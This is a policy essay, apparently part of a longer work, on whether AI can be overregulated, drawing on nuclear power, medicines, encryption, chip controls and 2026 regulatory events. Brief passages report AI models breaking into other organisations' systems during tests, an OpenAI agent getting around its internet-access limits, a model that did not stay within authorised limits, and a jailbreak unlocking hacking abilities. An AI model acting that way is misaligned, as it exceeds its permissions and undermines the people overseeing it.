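Narayanan and Kapoor would say that the measures of speed above track the wrong thing. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute distinguishes *invention* (new methods, such as a better language model), *innovation* (products built with them), *adoption* (one person's or firm's decision to use a product) and *diffusion* (the spread of use through society). Test scores measure invention, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that benefits and risks come mainly from use, which spreads only as fast as people and organisations change.

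Their main historical example is electricity. Factories gained little from it for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until owners redesigned whole buildings around production lines. Their evidence on AI includes a hospital tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. One reason was that its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. They also cite a survey from August 2024 in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours.

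If they are right, society has more time than METR's chart suggests, and existing regulators can deal with most uses as they spread. Their argument also weakens one objection to strict rules, because a year's delay matters less if hospitals and factories would have taken a decade to use the model anyway.

But Narayanan and Kapoor concede an exception in a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. For misuse, slow adoption increases the danger because it mostly holds back the defenders. A criminal can use a new model the day it appears, while a hospital may need months to approve, buy and install the defence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, but they think open-weight models would catch up within a few months, so they still put resilience first.

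A critic replies in the online essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* that slow adoption is evidence about institutions more than about the technology, and that a gradual change can still be unprecedented. The critic thinks social media, search engines and smartphones, which spread over years rather than decades, are closer comparisons than electricity. The survey also left out businesses that build AI into their own software.

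The critic is right that slow adoption can't prove that AI is ordinary. OpenAI's researchers use $2,400 of agent time a day, which shows that people can adopt AI quickly when they build it and work entirely on computers. But the critic concedes that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to the truth about the job market in 2035, and doesn't ask for a slowdown either. The critic argues that, because AI is abnormal, democracies must not slow their defences while their adversaries speed up.

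### The Collingridge dilemma

In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem for regulators now known as the *Collingridge dilemma*. A technology is easy to change early on, but nobody knows then what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Regulators can therefore have little time between knowing too little to write a good rule and finding the technology hard to change.

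Each side of the AI debate usually stresses one half of the dilemma. Opponents of strict rules point to how little anyone knows, and to the biologists who feared gut bacteria that turned out to be harmless. Supporters point to how hard it was to remove lead from petrol once cars and refineries depended on it.

Rapid progress shortens the time between the two stages, which seems to make the dilemma worse. But it also makes some choices less permanent. A mistake in a reactor's design may last for decades, while a company may replace a flawed AI model within months. The changes made around the models are harder to undo, such as when schools reorganise their teaching, firms stop employing people who can do the work, or others download the weights. A regulator with limited knowledge can therefore wait longer to act on the faults of a particular model than on these changes.

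Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct, and Gans proposes something similar for research. He notes that in nuclear power, military needs influenced the choice of reactor designs, and the industry kept them although others might have been safer or more efficient. He fears that AI companies will likewise concentrate on one kind of system, and that by the time it proves harmful the alternatives will be too far behind to replace it. Governments could fund research on those alternatives now. This wouldn't block any product, so it couldn't cause a false rejection, but keeping the alternatives usable would cost more the faster the leading systems improve.

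## Is the money behind AI too strong for regulation to stifle it?

A government can overregulate AI only if it can hold AI back. Some people who accept the history of nuclear power doubt that any government could, because of AI's commercial momentum. A utility that found reactors too much trouble could order coal or gas plants instead, which make the same electricity. Engineered crops depended on food companies that were nervous about their customers. Monsanto began selling an insect-resistant potato called NewLeaf in the United States in the mid-1990s, with regulators' approval. It dropped the potato in 2001 after McDonald's and other large buyers turned it down.

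AI has fewer reluctant buyers. Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026) reports that more than half of Fortune 500 companies each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in revenue in the year to September. Technology companies have invested enormous sums, and US officials see AI as a race with China. On this view, strict rules would never pass or would soon collapse.

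### How much money there is

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the *Financial Times*, puts the total at $207 billion and says most of it went on chips and data centres.

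Anthropic's revenue figures up to June come from its filing with the US securities regulator, as reported in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026). The later quarterly figures come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI have historically counted revenue differently, so their totals aren't directly comparable.

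| Figure | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic revenue, 2024 | $386 million | Annual accounts, which auditors must check for a US share offering |
| Anthropic revenue, 2025 | $4.6 billion | Annual accounts, as above |
| Anthropic revenue, first half of 2026 | $16.3 billion | Half-year accounts, usually unaudited |
| Anthropic revenue, third quarter of 2026 | About $17 billion | Company's figure, unaudited |
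| OpenAI revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed source, unaudited |
| OpenAI annualised revenue, end of November 2026 | About $50 billion | Press reports, unaudited |
| Four firms' capital spending, third quarter of 2026 | $207–210 billion | Quarterly reports, unaudited |
| Four firms' capital spending, all of 2026 | $720–740 billion | Companies' forecasts |

*Annualised revenue* projects the current pace of sales over a full year, so it can far exceed what a company has earned. OpenAI expects revenue of only about $35 billion for all of 2026, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* (2026).

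Reported losses also need careful interpretation. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge caused by the rise in the company's value. Its operating loss was $693 million, about 4% of revenue. OpenAI's operating losses are much larger. Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter* puts its third-quarter operating loss at $10.9 billion, more than its revenue.

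These figures show strong demand, but also an industry that depends on investors' confidence. Google, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion of free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) in the third quarter of 2025. A year later it was minus $45.2 billion, and after the big companies reported their results, their combined market value fell by nearly $900 billion. OpenAI's annualised revenue did not grow in October or November, leaving it nearly 20% below the company's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). OpenAI has also cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion.

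Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, a record for a first share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). But The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that the company has committed to spend nearly $900 billion on computing, about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. It can meet those commitments only if sales keep growing fast, so a rule that slowed sales for a few years could hurt it badly.

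Nuclear power also once looked unstoppable. In the early 1970s, the government expected reactors to supply most of the country's electricity by 2000, and someone could reasonably have argued that the industry had too much money and official support for rules to stop it.

### Valuable technologies that people held back

AI Impacts' resisted technological temptations project examines when worries about harm to other people can overcome a large incentive to pursue a technology. Jeffrey Heninger investigated three cases for the project. An AI Impacts summary table gives rough values for what society gave up in each case.

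- **Nuclear power:** $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year.
- **Geoengineering:** $1–10 trillion a year by the middle of this century. The idea is to spray reflective particles into the upper atmosphere to cool the planet.
- **Human challenge trials:** $1–10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives in the Covid-19 pandemic alone. In these trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works.

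Geoengineering is the most surprising case, because AI Impacts estimates that it would cost only $1–10 billion a year, about a thousandth of the benefit. It isn't explicitly illegal, but governments don't do it because nobody has done enough research to know that the risks are small. That research hasn't happened because most climate scientists oppose it, which makes it hard to fund, and because environmental groups campaign against particular experiments. In 2021, for example, Harvard researchers called off a balloon flight in Sweden after objections from environmental groups and the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people there. The flight would only have tested equipment and released no particles.

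This restraint may be weakening, as in 2025 ARIA, a British government research agency, began funding a programme that includes small outdoor experiments. The estimated benefit also assumes that geoengineering would work as hoped. If it had bad side effects, people may have been right to hold it back.

Challenge trials could save time because an ordinary vaccine trial has to wait for enough volunteers to catch the disease naturally. Heninger says regulation has nearly eliminated challenge trials. Britain ran one for Covid-19 in 2021, with 36 volunteers, but only after regulators had approved the first vaccines. A commenter on *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations*, a forum post on the three cases, found the claims about how much challenge trials could have sped up Covid vaccines hard to take seriously. The commenter has a point, since manufacturers needed months to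 make enough doses for everyone, and a faster trial would not have sped up the building of factories.

The project also looked specifically for technologies that people had resisted, so its cases can't show how often the money wins.

### Can officials recognise a technology that is worth a fortune?

People who think AI is different often say it would be too profitable for any government to give up. In a piece AI Impacts published in late 2023, Heninger answers that officials don't know AI will be so profitable: "They know that someone is telling them this." Promoters of other technologies made grand promises too. Excalibur, an American Cold War weapons project, was supposed to destroy dozens of Soviet missiles as they launched, but it proved infeasible.

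This answer was stronger in 2023, when Anthropic's revenue was $41 million. Officials can now read accounts showing about 400 times as much in half a year, so they can be fairly sure that businesses find AI useful. They still can't check the larger promises, such as cures for most diseases or 10% annual economic growth, and the case for accepting a serious risk depends mostly on such promises.

Heninger also doubts that a strict country would simply lose its industry to a lax one. Most innovation in a field happens in a few cities with skilled people, available capital and reliable laws, which are hard to recreate elsewhere. In the pandemic, Russia and China loosened some of their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did, but the vaccines were less effective. This argument is harder to apply to AI, because China already has capable developers. In December 2026, EconoTimes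 reported that the Chinese company MiniMax had released an open model with 2.74 trillion parameters, optimised for Chinese-made chips. A model's size doesn't show how good it is, but there would clearly still be developers elsewhere if American rules held back those in the United States.

### Were those technologies just worth less?

Another reply to Heninger is that none of his technologies offered gains on the scale of AI. If gains mean value to society, this is true of nuclear power but not of all his examples. Heninger estimated that the saving from nuclear power was about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity, because coal and gas were nearly as cheap. But by AI Impacts' figures, geoengineering and challenge trials were each worth trillions.

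The argument that money will protect AI from overregulation is stronger if it is about profit rather than public benefit. Nobody can charge the world for a cooler climate, and drug companies sold their Covid vaccines without challenge trials, so no company stood to earn trillions by fighting for either one. An AI company can charge for almost everything its models do. The three cases show that societies sometimes give up huge public benefits when no powerful company would profit from them. They are much weaker evidence that a government would keep investors from hundreds of billions of dollars in sales.

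### Why a rich drug industry still needs permission

Medicines are a better test of whether an industry's money can protect it from regulation, because drug companies earn more than a trillion dollars a year worldwide and still can't sell a new drug without approval. The thalidomide disaster of the early 1960s helped get the American law passed, but it can't by itself explain why the law has survived for more than 60 years.

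One likely reason drug approval has lasted is that established companies can live with it. Their competitors have to run the same expensive trials, which small firms find hardest to afford. Patents then protect an approved drug from direct competition for years, and a 1984 law restores some of the patent time lost to testing and review. Companies have also used their influence to speed up approval, and since 1992 they have paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers. Abolishing approval would also hurt them, because insurers and doctors use it to decide which drugs to trust.

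The 1962 drug law did not ruin the pharmaceutical industry, even though the number of new drugs fell sharply afterwards. So an industry's wealth is a poor measure of whether the public is losing out. AI developers could also stay rich by selling permitted models while a regulator blocked better ones, and the companies with the most money to lobby might not object much.

AI companies would probably mind a long review more than drug companies do, because it would use up a much larger share of an AI model's commercial life than of a patented drug's.

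### Companies that paused anyway

The events of 2026 show how much AI development can slow without a strict law. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI said it had paused, for two weeks, some of the training that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training for several weeks, after disclosing that its models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. In September an OpenAI agent got around limits on its internet access, and the company announced a wider pause covering training, testing and the use of tools by its most capable models. It later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits.

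These were costly decisions for companies competing this hard, and no licensing law required them. But most didn't last long, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. They also followed public embarrassments, so they are weak evidence of what a company would do about a danger that outsiders couldn't see.

Some people in the industry have asked for more than pauses. In September an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for companies to slow down in developing the most advanced models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident its systems were safe and would "not bend to either business or political pressure", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not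 to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

Anthropic is more guarded in its filing to investors. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company says it will accept outside evaluators on the inside but will not slow down alone, and that it would lose to its rivals if it didn't use AI to build better AI. He also notes that the founders will largely keep control through a special class of share, so ordinary investors couldn't easily force them to speed up. But Amodei and his six co-founders own stakes worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price, which gives them their own reason to keep going.

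Investors don't seem to expect much to change. Amodei published a letter on frontier AI safety around the start of December, and EconoTimes reports that the financial firm Wedbush expected no material near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or its need for computing power.

### Data centres on the ballot

AI investment has faced much stronger resistance where companies need to build something. In November 2026, towns in ten states voted on more than 40 measures to restrict data centres. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* counts 41, and *The midterms' biggest loser is a political lesson* counts 47. Both report only one win for the industry, in Harwood, North Dakota. The Ohio cities of Urbana and Hubbard banned data centres with 76% and 77% of the vote, according to Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers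 in the midterms*.

Money didn't help technology companies much in the midterms. A campaign group quoted in Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) estimates that the companies and their allies outspent local opponents by about 100 to 1. Elon Musk, whose company xAI runs some of the largest data centres, spent $474 million on the midterms, more than any individual had ever given in one election. Slade and colleagues, who write for a campaigning outlet, say that $224 million of that went on Texas, where both of his preferred candidates lost.

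Texas matters most because it accounts for roughly a quarter of the data-centre capacity due to open in the United States by 2030. The Republican governor, Greg Abbott, had encouraged the industry, then paused new grid connections during an energy audit. He lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised an immediate moratorium on approvals and construction. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that the state's senator-elect, James Talarico, wants to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres that may soon cost the state $3.3 billion.

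A Pew survey cited in FOX 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026) also found that six in ten adults were uncomfortable with having a new data centre in their area. But in a poll of Wisconsin voters, data centres ranked below the cost of living, immigration and the economy. The local measures drew only about 266,000 votes in total, mostly in places where opponents had already organised.

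Local opposition that grew into a national movement was one of the reasons people held back nuclear power, according to AI Impacts. A data centre resembles a reactor in needing land, power and tolerant neighbours, but many opponents are worried about electricity bills, water and pollution, and someone who votes against a data centre may happily use the models that run in it. Computing is also easier to move than a power station, since a data centre in another state or country can serve the same customers. Analysts quoted in The Free Press Journal expect tighter oversight rather than broad bans, and say projects may go elsewhere. Votes against data centres show that the industry can lose politically, but they haven't yet blocked the release of any model.

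### AI and the nuclear rules

AI's momentum has helped loosen nuclear regulation. Guerra and Khlaaf report that AI companies hope to draw between 5 and 50 gigawatts from nuclear power by 2028. A large reactor produces about one gigawatt and often takes 10 to 20 years to develop, so new plants could not supply that much in time. Guerra and Khlaaf argue that the resulting pressure has pushed regulators to reconsider two principles of radiation protection, which the pair defend, without tested alternatives. In May 2025 the president ordered the NRC to reform, and they say that such changes, justified by a supposed AI arms race, have also weakened regulators' independence.

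They also worry that AI companies are investing in the nuclear firms that would supply them, which could create conflicts of interest. Another worry is that some firms want language models to draft licensing documents, although the purpose of writing those documents is to make engineers think through why a plant is safe.

Critics attacked both radiation principles long before data centres needed so much power, so AI is at most one cause of the change. If the old rules did more harm than good, as they probably did in some respects, pressure from the companies could also fix a mistake that decades of argument had not. But the companies want electricity quickly, so they have as much reason to oppose a sensible rule as a wasteful one. The episode suggests that the regulatory ratchet is not permanent, because a rich enough customer can loosen it.

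### Two different conclusions

People often conflate two conclusions they draw from AI's momentum. One is a prediction that governments won't overregulate AI, because the industry is too strong. The other is a recommendation that governments should regulate AI more, because competition pushes companies to take risks they would otherwise avoid.

The industry's influence over nuclear rules and its lobbying against a draft federal order on AI in May 2026 support the prediction that it has too much political power for regulation to stifle AI, but the data-centre votes count against it. Even if the prediction is right, overregulation is still a serious worry, because the same momentum would make a mistake more harmful. Suppose a government is ten times less likely to stifle AI than it was to stifle nuclear power, but AI would be worth $1 trillion a year to society, compared with $10 billion for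 the lost reactors. The expected loss would still be ten times larger.

The recommendation needs evidence that competition makes companies less careful. Anthropic provides good evidence, because its chief executive wants everyone to slow down but the company says it won't do so alone. A rule that bound every developer would let each be careful without falling behind. But the recommendation doesn't specify which rule would work, and a wealthy industry can influence a rule's details even when it can't prevent the rule. Large developers might accept an expensive licence because it kept smaller rivals out, much as drug trials do.

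If AI revenue fell short of expectations and investors left, overregulation would become more likely, because the industry would have less money for lobbying and a harder time absorbing the cost of rules. The case for rules would also get stronger, because a developer that was losing billions and had promised to buy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of computing would be under more pressure to release a model before its safety team had finished.

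## Can a regulator stop an AI model from being released?

Even if voters and legislators want to hold AI back, a ban or a licence works only if someone can enforce it. Regulators of nuclear power, medicines and engineered crops could rely on a *chokepoint*, a stage that every developer must pass and that an authority can control. A finished AI model has no obvious chokepoint, but the companies that build it and the chips it needs may provide one.

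### Sites, pharmacies, fields and files

A utility can't build a power reactor in secret. It needs a large site, a connection to the grid and enriched uranium, which few countries produce. A drug company needs hospitals to run its trials and pharmacies to reach patients, and governments license both. Crops are harder to control because seeds multiply. Brazilian farmers planted smuggled engineered soya for years before their government legalised it. But inspectors can visit fields, and customs officers can test a shipload of grain.

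When an American company sold a poisonous liquid medicine in 1937, the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists to retrieve it. The medicine killed more than 100 people, but the inspectors recovered the remaining 234 gallons, according to *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing frontier AI. Inspectors couldn't retrieve a released AI model this way, because a trained model is a file that is easy to copy. At one byte per parameter, MiniMax's model of 2.74 trillion parameters takes up about 2.7 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary hard drive and takes about six hours to copy over a one-gigabit connection.

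*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a report for the research organisation RAND, compares how governments managed four earlier technologies. The table gives Vermeer's assessment. The entry for genetic engineering describes the 1970s.

| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Security or safety risks** | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
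| **Civilian and military uses** | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| **High barriers to competing** | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| **Physical assets to control** | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Vermeer concludes that controls on physical things work much better than controls on information. Governments tried to keep the design of nuclear weapons secret, but they concentrated on controlling uranium and plutonium, weapons tests and missiles. President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Only ten countries have ever built or acquired them, and South Africa gave its weapons up.

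AI resembles nuclear technology while a developer is training a model, because training takes enormous numbers of chips. Afterwards it resembles encryption, and Vermeer warns policymakers to be wary of any scheme that depends on controlling the distribution of software or model weights. But many of the most capable models never leave their developers' servers. Customers use them over the internet, so a government that can give orders to the developer can cut everyone off at once. Vermeer's warning applies mainly to open-weight models and stolen weights.

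### How the United States tried to control encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the 1970s, hardly anyone in the United States outside the government had much use for it. Then publicly funded academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets people exchange secret messages without first meeting to agree on a key. Banks, and later online shops, came to depend on it.

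The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, feared it would no longer be able to read them. Vermeer recounts that the agency first tried and failed to stop the National Science Foundation from funding cryptography research. It then warned an engineers' association that a symposium on cryptography would break arms export rules. The press portrayed the agency as harassing scientists, and Congress held hearings. In 1979 the NSA began talking to universities instead, and the two sides agreed on a limited security review of research.

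This consensus did not last, and for the next two decades the government classed strong encryption as a munition. Companies couldn't export products whose encryption exceeded a certain strength unless they kept a spare key for authorised requests. For most of the 1990s the usual limit was a 40-bit key, which has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer testing a million keys a second would try them all in 13 days, and a hundred such computers would take about three hours.

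The controls were hard to enforce. In their later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the government opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released encryption software. His supporters then published the program's source code as a printed book, which the controls didn't cover, and volunteers abroad scanned the pages. Protesters printed another encryption program on T-shirts.

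In 1996 a National Academies report concluded that wider use of cryptography would do more good than harm. Legislation and court cases about free speech also weakened the controls, and the government abandoned most of them within a few years.

Vermeer thinks the controls very likely limited the worldwide spread of strong encryption, but the people the security agencies worried about most could still get it. American software companies seem to have lost sales to foreign rivals. The controls also made Americans less secure, because they slowed the use of encryption at home and left weak "export-grade" options in common standards. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick some browsers and websites into using the old weak keys. The controls look like overregulation, although outsiders don't know how much useful intelligence the controls preserved.

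Encryption differs from frontier AI in two ways that favour AI regulators. A few mathematicians could invent encryption and any computer could run it, whereas by 2024 training the most capable AI models cost over $100 million. Vermeer also thinks the dangers of encryption were probably smaller than those people fear from AI, which would make imperfect controls on AI easier to justify. Encryption is most similar to open-weight models, whose developers might also claim the protection of free speech.

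### Chips, and how soon open models catch up

Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to enriched uranium. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the most advanced chips. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022. Such controls can slow a foreign developer. A government that tracked large chip purchases would also know who could train a frontier model.

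Chip controls are still a crude way to stop a dangerous release. Officials can limit how much computing a developer has, but the same chips can train a model that designs drugs or one that attacks hospitals. Running a finished model also takes far less computing than training it, so chip controls do little against a criminal who downloads published weights. Vermeer adds that controlling hardware may become impossible if people can build dangerous models on general-purpose computers.

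Narayanan and Kapoor consider chip controls a modest intervention about which reasonable people can disagree. But they say the techniques for building AI are widely known, and they expect open-weight models to catch up within months. They therefore think a policy of keeping dangerous abilities out of circulation would have to keep expanding, from restrictions on chips to restrictions on open-weight models and then on ordinary customers' access.

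Blocking a model achieves less if an open-weight model with the same abilities soon appears. Suppose a regulator blocks a model for a year and an open-weight equivalent appears after four months. The refusal keeps those abilities from both criminals and honest users for only four months. For the remaining eight months it protects nobody, but the blocked company keeps losing sales to its rivals. The four-month delay may still be worthwhile if hospitals and software companies use it to repair their systems.

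### From an "FDA for AI" to a voluntary order

In early May 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the White House's planned reviews of AI models to the FDA's work. Some of his colleagues regarded the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos as a national security emergency. David Sacks, who had left as White House AI adviser in March, replied that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months, so the government should strengthen American computer systems and leave American companies alone.

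On 21 May, Trump postponed an executive order on AI that he had planned to sign that day, saying that it "could have been a blocker". Görgen (2026), in *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, notes that the leaked draft was voluntary. It would have given the government access to the most advanced models for up to 90 days before launch, but it expressly ruled out any mandatory licence. Citing the *Washington Post*, he adds that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks had each spoken to the president shortly before the postponement. Sacks reportedly feared a regulatory ratchet, in which voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory.

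Görgen objects to the comparison with the FDA mainly because of who would do the reviewing. The FDA is a civilian agency that consults the public on its rules and must defend its decisions in court. Under the draft, the NSA would have tested the models in secret. He argues that an agency responsible for national security might find a model's hacking skills useful, so its review wouldn't assure the public that the model was safe.

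Trump signed the order on 2 June. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) describes it as nearly identical to the leaked draft. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR, identifies two notable changes: the government's access fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14, and officials also had to consult the Commerce Secretary. If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, it grows by about 19% in 30 days and 67% in 90.

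The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Trump began with the overregulation argument, writing that the country would "refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The order contains these provisions on new models:

- The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking abilities.
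- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
- Developers and officials choose together which partners get early access, so that the operators of critical systems can strengthen their defences.
- Nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence, permit or clearance for releasing a model.

The last provision stops officials from treating this order as a source of licensing power, but it doesn't stop them from using a power they find in another law.

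### The June restrictions

Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable was a limited version of Mythos that Anthropic had released to the public that week. In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, the department required a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched off both models for everyone. The Associated Press's *Anthropic Said Friday it Took Its Latest AI Models Offline* (2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict advanced models.

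The government acted because of a *jailbreak*, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details. The company had seen a demonstration in which the method found a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could also find. But according to public reports, another American company had warned officials that researchers had unlocked the model's full hacking abilities. Without the government's evidence, outsiders can't judge whether the letter was a false rejection.

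Anthropic also said it had worked with the US government for weeks before the launch to test Fable's safeguards. If so, its cooperation did not protect it from a stricter standard once customers were using the model. Reactor builders faced the same problem when the rules changed during construction. Anthropic claimed that applying the stricter standard to everyone would halt all new releases. It had an interest in saying so, but no developer has shown that its safeguards are impossible to bypass.

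The Commerce Department based its letter on a 2018 law about emerging technologies and on a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, written by lawyers at Mayer Brown and published on Mondaq, notes that the department had said in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department didn't already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter.

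On 26 June the department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. The same day, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6, but only for a small group of partners whose names it had given to the government. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that officials approved access customer by customer. OpenAI said it had agreed to the government's request because this was the best route to a wider release within weeks, but that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default. The request was formally voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the government restrict Anthropic's model.

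The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), after 18 days. The episode shows that the US government can stop a closed model from an American company within hours, whether or not a court would later uphold the decision. A similar letter would do little about a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

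### From August to November

Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by the beginning of August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, but the White House didn't publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported on 10 September that it was still confidential. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even say whether one took place. OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company had submitted Astra and called the process "productive".

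Keeping some of the tests secret makes sense, because publishing them could help attackers and let developers train a model to pass. Secrecy about the procedure is harder to justify, because developers need to know what the government expects of them. Without published results, outsiders also cannot tell whether reviews catch real dangers or merely delay launches.

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and audits for frontier models. The vice president said that day that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

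Neither the order on terminology nor the voluntary accord lets anyone stop a release. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name* (2026) notes that the order places no duties on private parties and has no penalties. The firm thinks the accord could still influence what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign it. This could matter in lawsuits, where a developer that skipped an audit its rivals had promised might look careless.

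Trump then announced the Super Intelligence Force, which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* describes as a body to coordinate federal AI policy. In November the Justice Department created its own task force. Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) reports that this task force will protect American AI from foreign governments, criminal gangs and fraudsters, so its targets are people who misuse or tamper with the technology. The president's science adviser had until late November to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence". Only Congress can make that definition law, but a new definition could change which products existing laws cover.

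None of these steps requires a company to get permission before releasing a model.

### What Europe and the states can do

The European Union has a clearer legal power to stop a model than the United States does. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For OpenAI, the maximum would be roughly $1 billion, based on the revenue it expects for 2026.

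A developer can launch a model without waiting for the Commission to agree, so this is not approval regulation. The model stays on sale until the Commission finds a reason to intervene. The Commission's orders apply only to the European market, and it can't remove copies of an open-weight model from people's computers.

American states have less power over releases. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, normally within 15 days. Each violation can cost up to $1 million. In 2024 the governor vetoed a bill that would have banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, also focuses on safety plans and incident reports.

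The Trump administration wants federal policy to override such laws. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes the June order as building on a December 2025 order about state AI laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs Congress or the courts.

| Authority | What it can do about a release | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
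| US Commerce Department | Demand an export licence by letter, with immediate effect | Disputed legal basis, no published standard |
| NSA and other US agencies | Test a model for up to 30 days if the developer agrees | No power to refuse |
| European Commission | Order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and fine it | No approval before launch, covers only the EU market |
| California | Fine a developer over missing safety plans or incident reports | No power to block a release |

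### What a licence to release would require

*Certified Safe* contains a detailed plan for approval regulation of frontier AI. It adapts the process by which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft:

1. A developer that plans to train a model with more than a set amount of computing must apply to a regulator.
2. The regulator authorises training after checking the developer's security, its timetable and its forecast of what the model will be able to do.
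3. The regulator monitors the training. Meanwhile it sets a list of requirements for release, called a certification basis, and the developer proposes an experiment to test each one.
4. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
5. If the model passes, the regulator issues a card with the conditions for legal use and instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

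The plan's supporters can argue that it suits the industry because few companies can afford to train a frontier model and they all follow similar steps. They can add that the regulator would see evidence that companies now keep to themselves. The chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Senate in 2023 that they supported some form of approval. Anthropic repeated in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, as long as the process is fair, transparent and based on technical facts.

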